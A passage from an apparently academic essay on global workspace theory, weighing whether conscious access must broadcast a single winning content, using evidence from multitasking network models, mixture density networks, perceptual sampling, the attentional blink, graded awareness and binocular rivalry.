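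Musslick and colleagues conclude that people do demanding tasks one at a time because control mechanisms protect shared representations, and that control itself is not limited to one task at a time. They compare control to traffic signals, which stop cars where roads cross. A city could build an overpass instead, but that takes longer and costs more. Human behaviour is also less rigid than a fixed bottleneck would suggest. Fischer and Plessow (2015) argue in *Efficient multitasking* that people can shift between serial and parallel processing, and *Is multitasking efficient?* notes that people particularly need to control interference when tasks share dimensions.

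This explanation competes with the workspace theorists' account as much as it supports it. Nothing in the networks of Feng or Musslick and their colleagues corresponds to a central broadcast. The limit arises wherever two routes cross, for instance in a code for the sounds of words. If that is why people struggle to do two things at once, their difficulty is weak evidence about how many contents a workspace can carry.

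The models are also very different from current artificial networks. Petri and colleagues used networks with 100 units in the middle layer and tasks that simply paired each input with a response. The limits of 14 or 20 tasks are not estimates for a large language model, whose vectors have far more dimensions and whose training is different. In 2023 Musslick and colleagues remarked that machine learning researchers were building networks to perform as many tasks as possible with shared representations, but paid little if any attention to whether the networks could perform several at the same time.

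### From tasks to contents

The workspace argument is about contents, so an argument about tasks does not automatically carry over to it. In the Stroop network, the word signal interferes with the spoken response because it was meant for the hand, whereas a workspace broadcast is meant for every consumer. When "snake" reaches both speech and movement, neither has received a signal meant only for the other, and "on the path" can arrive with it and improve both responses.

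Musslick and colleagues describe a model from communications engineering that comes closer to a broadcast. Each sender's message goes to every receiver connected to that sender, and a receiver gets a message correctly only if no other message reaches it. If every sender is connected to every receiver, as in a fully global broadcast, any two messages collide at every receiver. The graph method then gives a capacity of exactly one message at a time, however large the system is.

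This result depends entirely on the rule that two messages spoil each other whenever they arrive together, so it does not by itself prove that only one content can win. The rule applies regardless of what the messages mean, so it would exclude "snake" and "on the path" as firmly as "snake" and "rope". It is also false of any receiver that can read the two messages separately. To use this model in support of premise 2, one would first have to show that the consumers of a workspace cannot read simultaneous messages separately.

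The neural models make a similar assumption. Musslick and colleagues stipulate that a network can represent only one value on each dimension at a time, such as one ink colour or one spoken response. "Rope" and "snake" are two values on the dimension of object identity, so the model assumes they cannot coexist and cannot provide evidence for that claim. The assumption is most plausible for responses, since a person has only one voice. In the trained networks, Musslick and colleagues enforce it for responses with a separate competition for each response type. These competitions take place after the shared layer, so the networks commit to an answer at the output.

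The mechanism carries over because it depends only on the readout. Consumers that use the same connections for many purposes, as the voice does in the Stroop network, may well have a single fixed readout that mixes rivals, as the walker's movement process does.

Training could also produce such readouts. The networks that practised one task at a time never learned to keep tasks apart, and consumers that have only ever received one content at a time may likewise not have learned to keep contents apart. They would then read mixtures poorly, and the workspace would have to keep sending single contents. But this need would come from how the consumers were trained, and consumers that had learned from mixed broadcasts might cope with them.

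Crosstalk between contents is also a matter of degree. Suppose that, in the earlier readout formula, every content is at full strength and every pair of content vectors has a dot product of 0.1. A consumer that detects "snake" should read 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, with a cut-off at 0.5. One other content shifts the reading by 0.1, which is too little to cause an error. Five others shift it by 0.5, enough to make the consumer report a snake that is not there. With dot products of 0.01, it would take 50 other contents to produce the same error. Vectors with many dimensions leave room for many contents with very small overlaps, so if consumers read the contents separately, the number that can share the channel before crosstalk causes errors can be well above one.

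## Blending rival interpretations

Suppose every consumer can read the broadcast perfectly, so that crosstalk is not a problem. Each then receives the same information, that the shape on the path is probably a rope but possibly a snake, and still has to act on it. According to premises 3 and 4 of the argument, rival contents call for incompatible uses, and consumers that each resolve a mixture for themselves will diverge. Both premises hold only in some conditions.

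### When the average of two good answers is a bad one

A walker comes to a tree in the middle of the path and can go round it on either side. If steering left is −1 and steering right is +1, the average is 0, which leads straight into the tree.

A network can learn to output 0 even when its training works correctly. Suppose it learns from walkers who went left half the time and right half the time, and training minimises the average squared difference between its output and their examples. An output of +1 or −1 has a squared error of 0 on half the examples and 4 on the other half, for an average of 2. An output of 0 has a squared error of 1 on every example, so training favours 0 even though no walker gave that command.

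*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) derives the general result that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising squared error makes the output for an input x equal to the average of all the correct answers for x. The expected error is the squared distance between the output and that average, plus the spread of the correct answers around it. Training can reduce only the distance, so the output ends at the average even if the average is not a correct answer.

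Bishop's main example is a simulated robot arm with two links, of lengths 0.8 and 0.2. A network had to find the joint angles that would put the hand at a given point. The arm can reach some points with its elbow either up or down, and the average of the two postures is always a straight arm. For instance, if both postures bend the elbow at a right angle, the hand is about 0.82 from the shoulder, but straightening the arm moves it to 1.0. The best ordinary network had a typical error of 0.0578, and its largest errors were where both postures were possible.

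A mixture density network avoids this by producing a probability distribution over answers:

p(t | x) = Σ mᵢ(x) φᵢ(t | x)

Here t is a possible answer, each φᵢ is a bell curve with its own centre and width, and the weights mᵢ add up to 1. The network computes the centres, widths and weights from the input. With two curves, it can represent elbow-up and elbow-down separately, along with how probable each is. Both answers remain available until the arm has to move, when a controller can take the centre of the curve with the largest weight. Trained on the same data, this kind of network had an error of 0.0053, about a tenth of the other network's.

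Averaging is harmless when the outputs are labels. Suppose a network has one output for "rope" and one for "snake", and the correct answer is always 1 for one and 0 for the other. The average of the correct answers is then the probability of each label. For shapes that turn out to be ropes 80 per cent of the time, the outputs are 0.8 and 0.2. These are the strengths in the broadcast w = 0.8cᵣ + 0.2cₛ, and a consumer can use them as odds. The mixture becomes harmful only when a consumer turns it into a quantity such as an angle or a direction, because the value halfway between two good answers may be a bad one.

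### Eyes and hands that go in between

People sometimes make this mistake when they move their eyes. In *Visual attention is not deployed at the endpoint of averaging saccades* (Wollenberg, Deubel and Szinte, 2018), ten people saw two targets at the same distance from where they were looking and were asked to look at either one as fast as possible. Most eye movements landed on one of the targets when they were 90 degrees apart on a circle around the starting point, but about a third landed between them when they were 30 degrees apart.

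Just before the eyes moved, the researchers flashed a tilted pattern for 25 milliseconds at one of 24 positions, and people reported which way it tilted. Attention improves performance on this task, so higher sensitivity indicated where people were attending. When the two targets were closer together, sensitivity (where 0 is chance) was about 2.2 at either target, 0.6 at the midpoint and 0.3 elsewhere. Before eye movements that landed between the targets, people attended equally to both targets and showed no attentional benefit at the landing point. Wollenberg and colleagues conclude that these movements happen when attention has not finished selecting a target.

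This is good evidence that a movement system can turn two well-separated candidates into one bad command. It is weaker evidence about the workspace, because attending to two places differs from broadcasting two contents, and an eye movement that misses is easy to correct.

The distance between rival interpretations also matters in motion perception. Block describes an experiment in which Nichols and Newsome electrically stimulated a motion-sensitive area of the monkey brain to signal two directions at once. The monkey perceived an average of the two directions unless they were more than 140 degrees apart, in which case one suppressed the other completely. This makes sense if nearby directions are usually noisy signals of the same motion and opposite directions usually are not.

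People also reach between two targets when they have to start moving before they learn which one is correct. Researchers have often explained this as an average of two movement plans, but people may instead aim for the middle because they can still turn either way from there. In *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, Wong and Haith (2017) varied how fast people had to move. People reached for the middle only at slower speeds, where doing so improved their performance.

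Nashed, Diamond and colleagues (2017), in *Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization*, used the force with which people gripped an object to separate the two explanations. A robotic device pulled on the object so that reaching to either side required a firm grip, while reaching up the middle required very little. An average of the two side plans would include a firm grip, but a single plan for the middle would not. Their results favoured the single plan. Alhussein and Smith (2021), in *Motor planning under uncertainty*, used different manipulations and also found that people chose the movement that worked best under uncertainty. However, *Different planning policies for the initial movement velocity* describes the question as under debate.

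If these experiments are right, premise 3 is too broad. Two rival interpretations may call for incompatible final actions but still share a good action for now. A walker ten metres from the tree can keep going straight and choose a side later, but a walker one metre away cannot. Similarly, slowing down is a reasonable response to a shape that may be a rope or a snake.

### Will separate consumers agree?

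Premise 4 is easiest to defend if each consumer picks at random. Suppose five consumers all receive "rope 0.8, snake 0.2", and each independently chooses rope with probability 0.8 and snake with probability 0.2. The chance that all five choose the same one is

0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.328

so they agree only about 33 per cent of the time. Two consumers would agree 68 per cent of the time and ten only 11 per cent. If the workspace made one random choice and broadcast it, all of them would agree every time.

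But the consumers have no obvious reason to choose at random. As in the objection to premise 5, if they all follow the same fixed rule, they agree every time. Even random choices would match if the consumers shared one random number. They can therefore diverge only if they have independent noise or follow different rules.

Brains are plausibly noisy, and noise makes consumers disagree more often when the candidates' values are close. Suppose each of five consumers subtracts the snake value from the rope value and chooses rope if the result is positive, but each consumer's result has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. All five agree 89 per cent of the time when the values are 0.8 and 0.2, but only 11 per cent of the time when they are 0.55 and 0.45.

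A central selector would restore agreement among the consumers but not accuracy. With the same noise, it would choose the less probable candidate about 2 per cent of the time in the first case and 37 per cent in the second, and every consumer would then make the same mistake. Agreement may still be worthwhile for a body that can't safely do two things at once.

Different rules are at least as plausible as noise, since the consumers serve different functions. Speech might name the most probable candidate, while movement depends on how dangerous each one is. A walker could then stop and say "it's probably a rope" without being confused, because speech and movement would be responding differently to the same probabilities.

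### What it costs to discard the alternative

Suppose that stopping has a loss of 1, stepping on a snake has a loss of 100, and stepping on a rope has no loss. With a 0.2 chance of a snake, walking on has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the workspace broadcasts only "rope" and the movement system treats it as certain, the walker walks on, even though the expected loss is 20 times that of stopping.

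Stopping is better whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 per cent. A workspace that broadcasts only the more probable candidate would send "rope" whether that chance was 49 per cent or 0.5 per cent, even though the walker should stop in the first case and walk on in the second.

The selector could take into account the harm from each kind of error and broadcast "snake" whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 per cent. That would protect the walker's feet, but speech and memory would usually report and record a snake that was not there. The table compares four kinds of message when the chance of a snake is 0.2, assuming speech must name one candidate.

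| Message | Expected cost of movement | Chance that speech is right |
|---|---|---|
| "Rope", taken as certain | 20 | 80% |
| One random draw, taken as certain | 16.2 | 68% |
| "Snake", taken as certain | 1 | 20% |
| Both candidates with their probabilities | 1 | 80% |

The random draw has an expected loss of 16.2 because it produces "rope" 80 per cent of the time, with an expected loss of 20, and "snake" 20 per cent of the time, with a loss of 1. Only the message that gives both probabilities is best for both consumers. It requires consumers that can use probabilities, and a real scene might have dozens of candidates to list. But when one mistake is much worse than another, even an improbable candidate can be worth keeping.

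### Broadcasting a content with its confidence

A workspace could also broadcast a single winner along with a measure of its reliability. Shea and Frith argued for this in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition* (2019). Metacognition is the representation or evaluation of one's own mental states, and here it means confidence that a representation is correct.

In their model, specialised systems work unconsciously with rich sets of hypotheses, perhaps with full probability distributions. Each system sends the workspace a compressed summary consisting of one state of affairs and a confidence. Their example is deciding whether to shake someone's hand. The system for reaching and grasping estimates how easy a handshake would be, and the system for social understanding assesses whether the other person expects one. Confidence makes it possible to weigh these very different pieces of information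 against each other.

Confidence is most clearly useful when two sources measure the same thing. Suppose the shape looks 2 metres away, with a typical error of 0.1 metres, and a rustling sound seems to come from 3 metres away, with a typical error of 0.2. The standard method weights each estimate by one over its squared error, here 100 and 25, which gives 2.2 metres, while a plain average would give 2.5. Blending helps here because both estimates are noisy measurements of one distance. If the sound came from a different animal, the blended estimate could fall between the two animals, where there is nothing.

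Shea and Frith allow that a system whose workspace lacked confidence could reason and decide without tracking reliability, though less well. But they make the strong prediction that, in people, every representation in the workspace has a metacognitive component.

Some of Shea and Frith's evidence comes from tasks that load working memory. When people had to manipulate unrelated items in memory, their confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy on a perceptual task, but merely holding the items in memory did not have this effect. An electrical brain signal also appears about 100 milliseconds after a mistake, even when nobody has asked for a confidence judgement, but only if the person consciously saw the stimulus. Both findings fit the theory, but Shea and Frith acknowledge that mental load has wide-ranging effects. They also accept that some unconscious representations carry confidence,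 which makes the prediction hard to test exhaustively.

If the only alternative to a rope were a snake, a confidence of 0.8 in "rope" would be enough for the walker to decide whether to stop. But the other 0.2 might be a stick, and then there would be no reason to stop. Shea and Frith's example of an uncertain decision avoids this problem. A shopper who isn't sure that a chocolate bar is free of nuts doesn't buy it, because they expect to feel great regret if a nephew has an allergic reaction. Low confidence in "nut-free" is informative here because the only alternative is "contains nuts". When there are many alternatives, the consumers of the broadcast need information about which ones are still possible as well as how likely the winner is.

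Confidence can also be a poor measure of how narrowly one interpretation beat another. Block describes how Hakwan Lau, Megan Peters and their colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy as they decided whether noisy images showed faces or houses. The participants' decisions depended on the strength of both representations, but their confidence depended only on the strength of the winner. If the same is true on the path, "rope" could reach the consumers with high confidence even though "snake" had almost beaten it.

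### Conscious perception as one sample

Another proposal is that unconscious processes represent many possibilities with their probabilities, and that conscious perception draws one sample from them. The psychologists Edward Vul, Deborah Hanus and Nancy Kanwisher proposed this in 2009, and Dehaene adopted a version of it in a 2014 book on consciousness. Sampling would solve the coordination problem because the random choice would happen once, before the broadcast, and every consumer would receive the same result.

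*Bayesian theories of consciousness* describes a way to get one content from a probability distribution without sampling. On this "winning hypothesis" account, people consciously perceive whichever hypothesis currently has the highest probability. If the probabilities stayed at 0.8 for a rope and 0.2 for a snake, a walker would always see a rope on this account, whereas on the simplest sampling account the walker would see a snake one time in five.

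Vul and his colleagues tested the sampling idea with a rapid stream of 26 letters, one of which was circled. Each letter appeared for 20 milliseconds, with a gap of 47 milliseconds before the next. People named the circled letter and then made three more guesses, with the largest reward for getting it right first time. Their guesses behaved like separate draws from a spread of letters centred near the circled one. Later guesses did not cluster around the first mistake, as they should have if attention had picked out one wrong moment. The researchers concluded that attention had selected several letters to different degrees, while each response was all-or-none.

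In *Bayesian sampling in visual perception*, Moreno-Bote, Knill and Pouget (2011) tested a more exact prediction. In two experiments, they showed a total of seven people two sets of bars sliding across each other. Either set can appear to be behind the other, and perception switches between the two. During one-minute trials, participants held down a key to report which set looked farther away. The researchers varied the spacing of the bars together with either their speed or their stereoscopic depth, all of which affect which set looks farther away.

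If the time spent on each percept behaves like a probability, the effects of two independent cues should combine according to the formula

f = f₁f₂ / (f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂))

where f₁ and f₂ are the fractions of time that one percept dominates when only the first or only the second cue differs between the sets. For example, if one cue alone gives 0.7 and the other alone gives 0.8, the two together should give 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. If perception followed only the stronger cue, the answer would be 0.8. The formula fitted the results closely, although it had no adjustable parameters, both when the cues agreed and when they conflicted. The stronger-cue rule did not fit.

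The formula works equally well if the brain first raises the probabilities to some power and rescales them to add up to 1, so the result does not establish that people see an interpretation with a probability of 0.8 for 80 per cent of the time. Cubing 0.8 and 0.2, for instance, gives about 0.985 and 0.015 after rescaling. At high powers, sampling becomes almost the same as always choosing the most probable interpretation. Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that this could let the brain shift between the two strategies, since choosing the most probable interpretation is best when the world is stable, while sometimes trying the others is useful when it changes.

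In principle, consumers could also recover the probabilities by counting samples over time, but this would be slow because a percept tends to last hundreds of milliseconds before it switches. Even if the walker received a fresh sample every half second, 25 samples would take more than 12 seconds, and the estimated chance of a snake would still have a typical error of 0.08.

Block doubts that sampling explains ordinary perception. Brain cells that respond most to vertical lines also respond substantially to lines tilted by up to 30 degrees, yet a vertical bar straight ahead doesn't look tilted. If perception took one random sample from that range, the bar should often look tilted, and if it took many, the bar should show several tilts. He also argues that sampling models usually describe decisions made in answer to a question, such as whether a bar tilts left or right, whereas the sides of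 a computer screen look vertical without anybody asking. In the letter experiment, people who see 15 letters a second feel that they are guessing, which they don't normally feel when they see things.

Block's objection about decisions doesn't apply to the sliding bars, since perception of ambiguous displays switches even when people have no task. He accepts this for such displays in general, but thinks the probabilities may describe only the switches between percepts, not anything the percepts represent. He prefers an explanation based on competition, in which rival representations suppress one another or merge before anything becomes conscious. He points out that the stronger wrestler will probably win a match, although neither wrestler has to represent that probability.

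The power rule partly answers Block's point about illusions. If the brain raises the probabilities to a high power, nearly all the samples of a vertical bar will be close to vertical. But sampling then makes almost the same predictions as choosing a winner. *Perception is rich and probabilistic* argues instead that vision seems free of probability only because it is rarely imprecise. Someone who glimpses a star shape may well feel unsure how many points it had. The philosopher Siegel accepts that experiences may occasionally be states of uncertainty but argues that they never have the structure of a probability distribution.

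Clark suggests in *Beyond the 'Bayesian blur'* that experience seems definite because perception exists to serve action. This is close to the reasoning behind premise 3 and has the same weakness. A walker about to put a foot down needs one plan, but choosing a good plan may depend on knowing that the rope could be a snake.

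## How single and all-or-none conscious access is in people

The argument for a single winning content assumes that the human workspace carries one content at a time, admits each content fully or not at all, and does not mix competing contents. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested each assumption in people.

### Waiting for the workspace

When two stimuli arrive in quick succession and both need a response, people are slow to respond to the second, a delay called the psychological refractory period. In the attentional blink, people looking for two targets in a rapid stream of images often fail to see the second if it appears within about half a second of the first.

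Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2012), in *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*, produced both effects in one experiment. Participants heard a tone and pressed a key with one hand to show whether it was high or low. Between 100 and 900 milliseconds after the tone began, a Y or a Z appeared in a stream of ten letters a second, and participants pressed a key with the other hand to show which it was. They took about a quarter of a second longer to respond to the letter at the shortest interval than at the longest. At short intervals, showing the letter 100 milliseconds earlier made the response about 100 milliseconds slower, so people responded at about the same moment either way. On other trials they missed the letter, more often when they were slow to respond to the tone. Six of the 18 people with usable data rarely missed it, but all 18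 showed the delay.

Magnetic recordings from ten of the participants suggest at what stage the brain's processing of the letter was delayed. For roughly the first 350 milliseconds after the letter appeared, brain activity followed its usual timing. Even when people missed the letter, this early activity distinguished it from the other letters in the stream. Later activity, which spread to the frontal cortex, was delayed when people saw the letter and almost absent when they missed it. Marti and colleagues identify this later activity with ignition. On their account, the letter is held in a sensory buffer while the tone occupies the workspace. A short wait delays the response, but if the wait is long, the letter fades from the buffer before it can enter the workspace.

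An exception to the attentional blink is that people usually see both targets when the second comes immediately after the first and they are looking for the same kind of thing each time. If whatever enters the workspace together counts as one content, two consecutive letters might qualify. The workspace could then still be limited to one content at a time, but that content could include two letters that arrive at nearly the same moment.

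### Taking turns or sharing

After perceiving a stimulus, a person has to choose a response before moving. In the account above, only one task at a time can use this central stage. Tombu and Jolicoeur proposed in 2003 that two tasks can share it by dividing a fixed capacity, which slows both.

Suppose each task needs 100 milliseconds of perception, 300 of central processing and 100 of movement, and the second stimulus comes 100 milliseconds after the first. The table compares the results when the tasks take strict turns at central processing and when they share it equally.

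| | Strict turns | Equal sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first stimulus to first response | 500 ms | 700 ms |
| Time from second stimulus to second response | 700 ms | 700 ms |
| Length of the second task's central stage | 300 ms | 500 ms |

With sharing, the first task uses the central stage alone for 100 milliseconds. Its remaining 200 milliseconds of work then take 400 at half speed. By that time the second task has done 200 of its 300 milliseconds, and it finishes the rest at full speed. The second response comes at the same moment under both models because the total amount of work is the same. Its delay, the classic evidence for a bottleneck, therefore cannot distinguish them, but the speed of the first response and the length of the second task's central stage can.

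Marti and colleagues found neither sign of sharing. People responded to the tone equally fast at every interval, and the late activity for the letter started later but did not last longer. But the finding about duration is a null result from ten people, and the latest activity tended to last longer at short intervals when people were slow to respond to the tone. Marti and colleagues also accept that the sharing model can reproduce their results if all the capacity goes to one task and then to the other.

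Their instructions may have encouraged this, because participants had to respond to the tone first. *Dual-task interference with equal task emphasis* (2003) reports two experiments that gave neither task priority. People tended to make either both responses together or one well before the other. Responding together is hard to interpret, because someone can hold back a finished response until the other is ready. Making one response well before the other looks more like taking turns.

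*Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* found that, after modest practice, at least some people could do two tasks at once with almost no loss. Marti and colleagues, however, cite a study from their own group in which people practised for more than 10,000 trials, and their central stage became shorter but remained serial. These results may be compatible. If practice cuts the central stage to 50 milliseconds, the second task never waits longer than that, and a strict bottleneck becomes hard to detect.

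### Does a content enter with a jump?

In 2004 Claire Sergent and Dehaene asked people to rate how visible a word was during the attentional blink. Most ratings fell near the two ends of the scale. *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* found the same with digits followed by a mask, a pattern that makes the digit harder to see. When the mask came 33 milliseconds after the digit, people mostly reported seeing nothing, and at 66 milliseconds they mostly saw the digit. At intermediate delays the ratings split into two groups with few in between.

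Other experiments have found many ratings in the middle. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* lists masked shapes, moving dots, faint stripes and the masked words in Sergent and Dehaene's own study among the stimuli that produce them. A follow-up by Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn found middle ratings for words in the attentional blink, where Sergent and Dehaene had found almost none. In *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, Overgaard and colleagues (2006) compared ways of asking people what they saw and concluded that conscious perception has several levels.

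Ratings alone may not settle whether conscious access is all-or-none. A person who saw something clearly for an instant might choose the middle of the scale because they feel unsure, and a person with a vague impression might round it up or down. Brain activity offers another test, but it has to be compared across single trials rather than averaged. A barely audible sound might produce half the maximum response on average because every trial produces about half, or because half the trials produce the full response and the rest none. In the second case, responses vary much more from trial to trial, and this variation shrinks for much louder or fainter sounds because nearly all trials then end in the same state. A peak in variability at the threshold of hearing is therefore a sign that the response is all-or-none.

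Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, played vowels in noise to 20 people. For about the first 250 milliseconds, the brain's response changed gradually with the strength of the vowel. From then until about 700 milliseconds, trials split into a high state and a low one. The state predicted fairly well whether the person would report hearing the vowel, although the researchers had separated the two states without using any reports.

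The split also appeared when people had no task involving the sounds. The researchers occasionally asked them what was on their mind, and their brain state after the latest vowel helped predict whether they would answer "the sound". Deciding what to report therefore can't be the only cause of the split.

Stronger vowels produced larger responses in the high state, but in the low state the response was the same regardless of vowel strength. This is good evidence against the strict form of the all-or-none claim and for the loose form, in which strength can vary above an entry level.

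It is less clear that the jump happens in a global workspace. Without a task, the response lacked the P300, a brain wave that workspace theorists had taken as a mark of conscious access. Sergent and colleagues suggest that, when there is no task, the brain shares sensory information across a "global playground", which becomes a workspace when a task recruits decision processes. But the recordings could not rule out that the remaining activity came only from the temporal lobes, which process sound, in which case the experiment found a jump in hearing and not in a broadcast.

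Some evidence for gradual awareness is compatible with the loose form too. *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness* compared magnetic recordings of brain activity with people's ratings of how clearly they saw images. For most of the time after an image appeared, a model in which brain activity varied gradually with the ratings fit the recordings better than one with discrete states. The loose form allows degrees among the things people see, so this result would contradict it only if the gradation continued smoothly down to images they did not see at all.

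The problem with averages affects the experiment in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* (Kumar and Srinivasan, 2026). People identified a letter, then said whether a faint photograph behind it showed an indoor or an outdoor scene and how clearly they had seen the scene. In the fitted curves, the average clarity rating rose from 10 to 90 per cent of its range over about 8 percentage points of contrast when the letter task was easy and about 13 when it was hard. Kumar and Srinivasan conclude that awareness becomes more graded when attention is scarce. However, the average would rise just as gradually if awareness were all-or-none on each trial but the contrast at which it jumped varied from trial to trial, and varied more when people were distracted.

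### Guesses and faint impressions

Experimenters can also ask people to reproduce what they saw, for instance by choosing a colour on a wheel. Some answers should be random guesses if the colour sometimes fails to reach awareness at all, whereas answers should be less precise if it reaches awareness faintly.

Sy, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Conscious perception can be both graded and discrete*, found both patterns in the attentional blink. When the two targets competed because they shared a visual feature, their tilt, people reported the second target less precisely. When the targets looked different and people had to switch between features, they made more random guesses. Sy and colleagues infer that competition in perception causes a graded loss, while pressure on later, central stages causes an all-or-none loss. This would suit workspace theory, since its bottleneck is central.

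But the method may not be able to separate guesses from faint impressions. Cohen, Keefe and Brady (2023), in *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum*, explain the same kind of data with a single quantity, the strength of the impression. In their model, seeing purple strongly boosts the signal for purple, boosts similar colours less, and barely affects distant colours such as yellow and green. Random noise is then added to every colour's signal, and the person picks the colour with the strongest result. When the impression is weak, noise often puts a distant colour on top. All the distant colours have about the same chance of being picked, so the errors look like random guesses even though, in the model, the person had some impression of the colour on every trial.

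Cohen and colleagues tested this model on 97 people from earlier studies, including the one by Sy and colleagues, and on 15 people in a new masking experiment. It outperformed the models that earlier researchers had used to argue for all-or-none awareness. This is a serious objection to treating guesses as evidence of a jump, but it weakens the evidence from brain variability less. In a reproduction task, people have to answer even when they saw nothing, and unconscious information might influence their answers. Marti and colleagues note that a word people miss in the attentional blink can still affect how they process later words. People's ability to reproduce what they were shown might therefore decline gradually while their awareness jumps.

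Another way to reconcile the results is partial awareness, a hypothesis that Kouider and colleagues proposed in 2010 within workspace theory. As Kumar and Srinivasan describe it, levels of a stimulus, such as its colour, shape and meaning, can gain access independently. At dusk, "thin" and "on the path" might enter the walker's workspace while "snake" does not. The walker would be fully aware of those two features but would report a glimpse of something, which sounds like faint awareness of a snake.

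This preserves the all-or-none claim but undermines the number claim. If features can enter separately, they are separate contents under the rule that a content is whatever enters and leaves as a unit, so a workspace that holds two of them holds two contents. A theorist could reply that features merge once they are in, but would then have to explain what merging involves beyond being present together.

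Two further studies suggest that awareness during the attentional blink does not depend on one simple gate. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* found that the blink impairs neurally separable processes for detecting and identifying a target. *Two faces of perceptual awareness during the attentional blink* (2022) found that people had no partial knowledge of missed targets when they focused on a single location, but that awareness could be gradual when they spread their attention more widely. It proposes an adaptive gate that can operate anywhere between all-or-none and gradual.

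### Fame in the brain

Access could also be graded by how many processes a content reaches. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to fame, which a person can have more or less of. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, contrasts this with Dehaene's view that an ignited content becomes available to all the processes that could use it. In Dennett's view, a content can influence some processes and not others, and there is no single workspace, only many competing processes.

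This kind of grading, in how many systems a message reaches, is independent of the message's strength. A full-strength "snake" might reach the systems for movement and memory but not speech, while a faint one might reach all three. This grading also conflicts with premise 1 of the argument for a single winner, that every consumer receives the same message.

Schwitzgebel thinks the choice between the two views depends on how often contents are partly famous. Some visual illusions seem to be examples: people say that one of two equal objects looks smaller, but open their fingers equally wide when reaching for them. People also adjust their posture using many sources of information that they can't fully report. A defender of ignition can reply that such cases are unusual, that specialised processes may exchange some information without the workspace, or that people fail to report some of what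 they experience. On the ignition side, Dehaene and Naccache cite the same dissociation between report and grasp as an example of how limited introspection is.

The defender's second reply is plausible, since nobody claims that every signal in the brain passes through the workspace. But it weakens the case for a shared winner. Different estimates of size guide the person's speech and grasp. This is the danger raised in premise 4, yet the person is better off for it, because the estimate guiding the hand is correct.

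### When each eye sees something different

The evidence so far concerns contents that arrive alone or one after another. In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, such as a house to the left and a face to the right, so that two incompatible pictures seem to occupy the same place. People usually see the house for a few seconds, then the face, then the house again, rather than a blend of the two. This is true whether the brain samples an interpretation at random or the stronger one suppresses the other.

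People don't always see a single picture, though. During a switch, they see a patchwork, with part of the house in one area and part of the face in another, and this often lasts longer if the pictures are large. If the pictures are faint or appear very briefly, people may see both, one laid over the other.

A patchwork is consistent with the rule against blending, because each patch shows only one of the pictures. "House on the left" and "face on the right" are even compatible, although no ordinary object looks like that. But the patchwork does show that different pictures can win in different places at the same time. If a single central choice determined what the whole "audience" received, the entire picture should change at once.

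An overlay comes closer to a mixture, but people can see it as two transparent layers, which again makes the contents compatible. A true blend would be a single object halfway between a house and a face. True blends occur when the rivals are more similar, as with the two directions of motion in Block's example. So the rule against blending holds best for rivals that have no sensible midpoint.

Rivalry seems to favour coherent interpretations. In 1996 Ilona Kovács and colleagues cut up two pictures and gave each eye a jumble of pieces from both. People still saw a whole picture some of the time, which meant their brains had combined pieces from the two eyes. But researchers disagree about how much of the competition takes place in early visual areas. If most of it does, the workspace may receive a picture that is already consistent, and its own limit would have little to do with that consistency.

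### Several items in the same neurons

Groups of neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex can carry several items at once. In 2022 Xie and colleagues, including Dehaene, recorded thousands of these neurons while monkeys remembered a sequence of places and then reproduced it. During the delay, the activity was close to a sum of separate patterns, one for the first place, one for the second and so on. Largely overlapping groups of neurons carried these patterns, but each pattern had its own set of directions in the space of neural activity, so a decoder could recover every place.

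A simple version of this code also illustrates why rivals for the same slot differ from contents in different slots. Suppose the places lie on a ring, and the neurons represent the first place as a direction around a circle. If a monkey hesitated between two candidates for the first place that were 60 degrees apart, its neurons might add the two directions, which would give the place halfway between them. If the candidates were opposite each other, the sum would be zero. The same neurons could still represent the second place, because it has its own circle, so such a code can hold many contents but only one value in each slot.

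Dehaene and Naccache mention these recordings as a hint that the brain may represent contents with overlapping vectors rather than the dedicated cells the original neuronal theory predicted. The recordings do not show that three contents are broadcast at once, because the prefrontal cortex might store all three places while only one is in the workspace, or the whole sequence might count as one content.

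The other way is to alternate. Caruso and colleagues (2018) recorded from the inferior colliculus, a hearing centre in the midbrain, while monkeys located one sound or two simultaneous sounds. With two sounds, some neurons switched between the firing rates they had for each sound alone, either from trial to trial or within a trial. Averaging their activity over time would have made these neurons appear to blend the two sounds, although they represented one at a time.

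Studies of human attention face the same difficulty. *Visual attention*, a 2026 review, warns that evidence for attending to two places at once often comes from averages over many trials, which could look the same if people attended to one place on some trials and to the other on the rest. It says that experiments have often found attention to be indivisible, but that the debate continues.

The switching neurons also suggest a different purpose for alternation: it could preserve information about both sounds. The monkeys had to look towards both, so the brain did not need to eliminate either one. The midbrain is also far removed from any global broadcast, so a serial code there probably does not serve to keep a workspace's consumers consistent with one another.

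### A limit without a conflict

Baars's example of the star and the thumb suggested that contents can interfere without contradicting each other. The experiment with the tone and the letter is firmer evidence, because the tone delayed responses to the letter even though both can be present at once and participants answered them with different hands.

Taking turns might protect the link between each stimulus and its response, rather than consistency. Marti and colleagues describe a proposal by Logan and Gordon (2001) that people do two tasks in sequence so that, for example, the letter doesn't trigger a key meant for the tone. This would be a form of coherence, and the mix-up it prevents resembles the crosstalk between tasks that share a pathway. But if working in sequence is a strategy for preventing mix-ups, it should matter less for very different tasks and might disappear with practice.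 Marti and colleagues also cite experiments in which people missed the second target even when they only had to perceive the first, not respond to it, which a need to protect responses can't easily explain.

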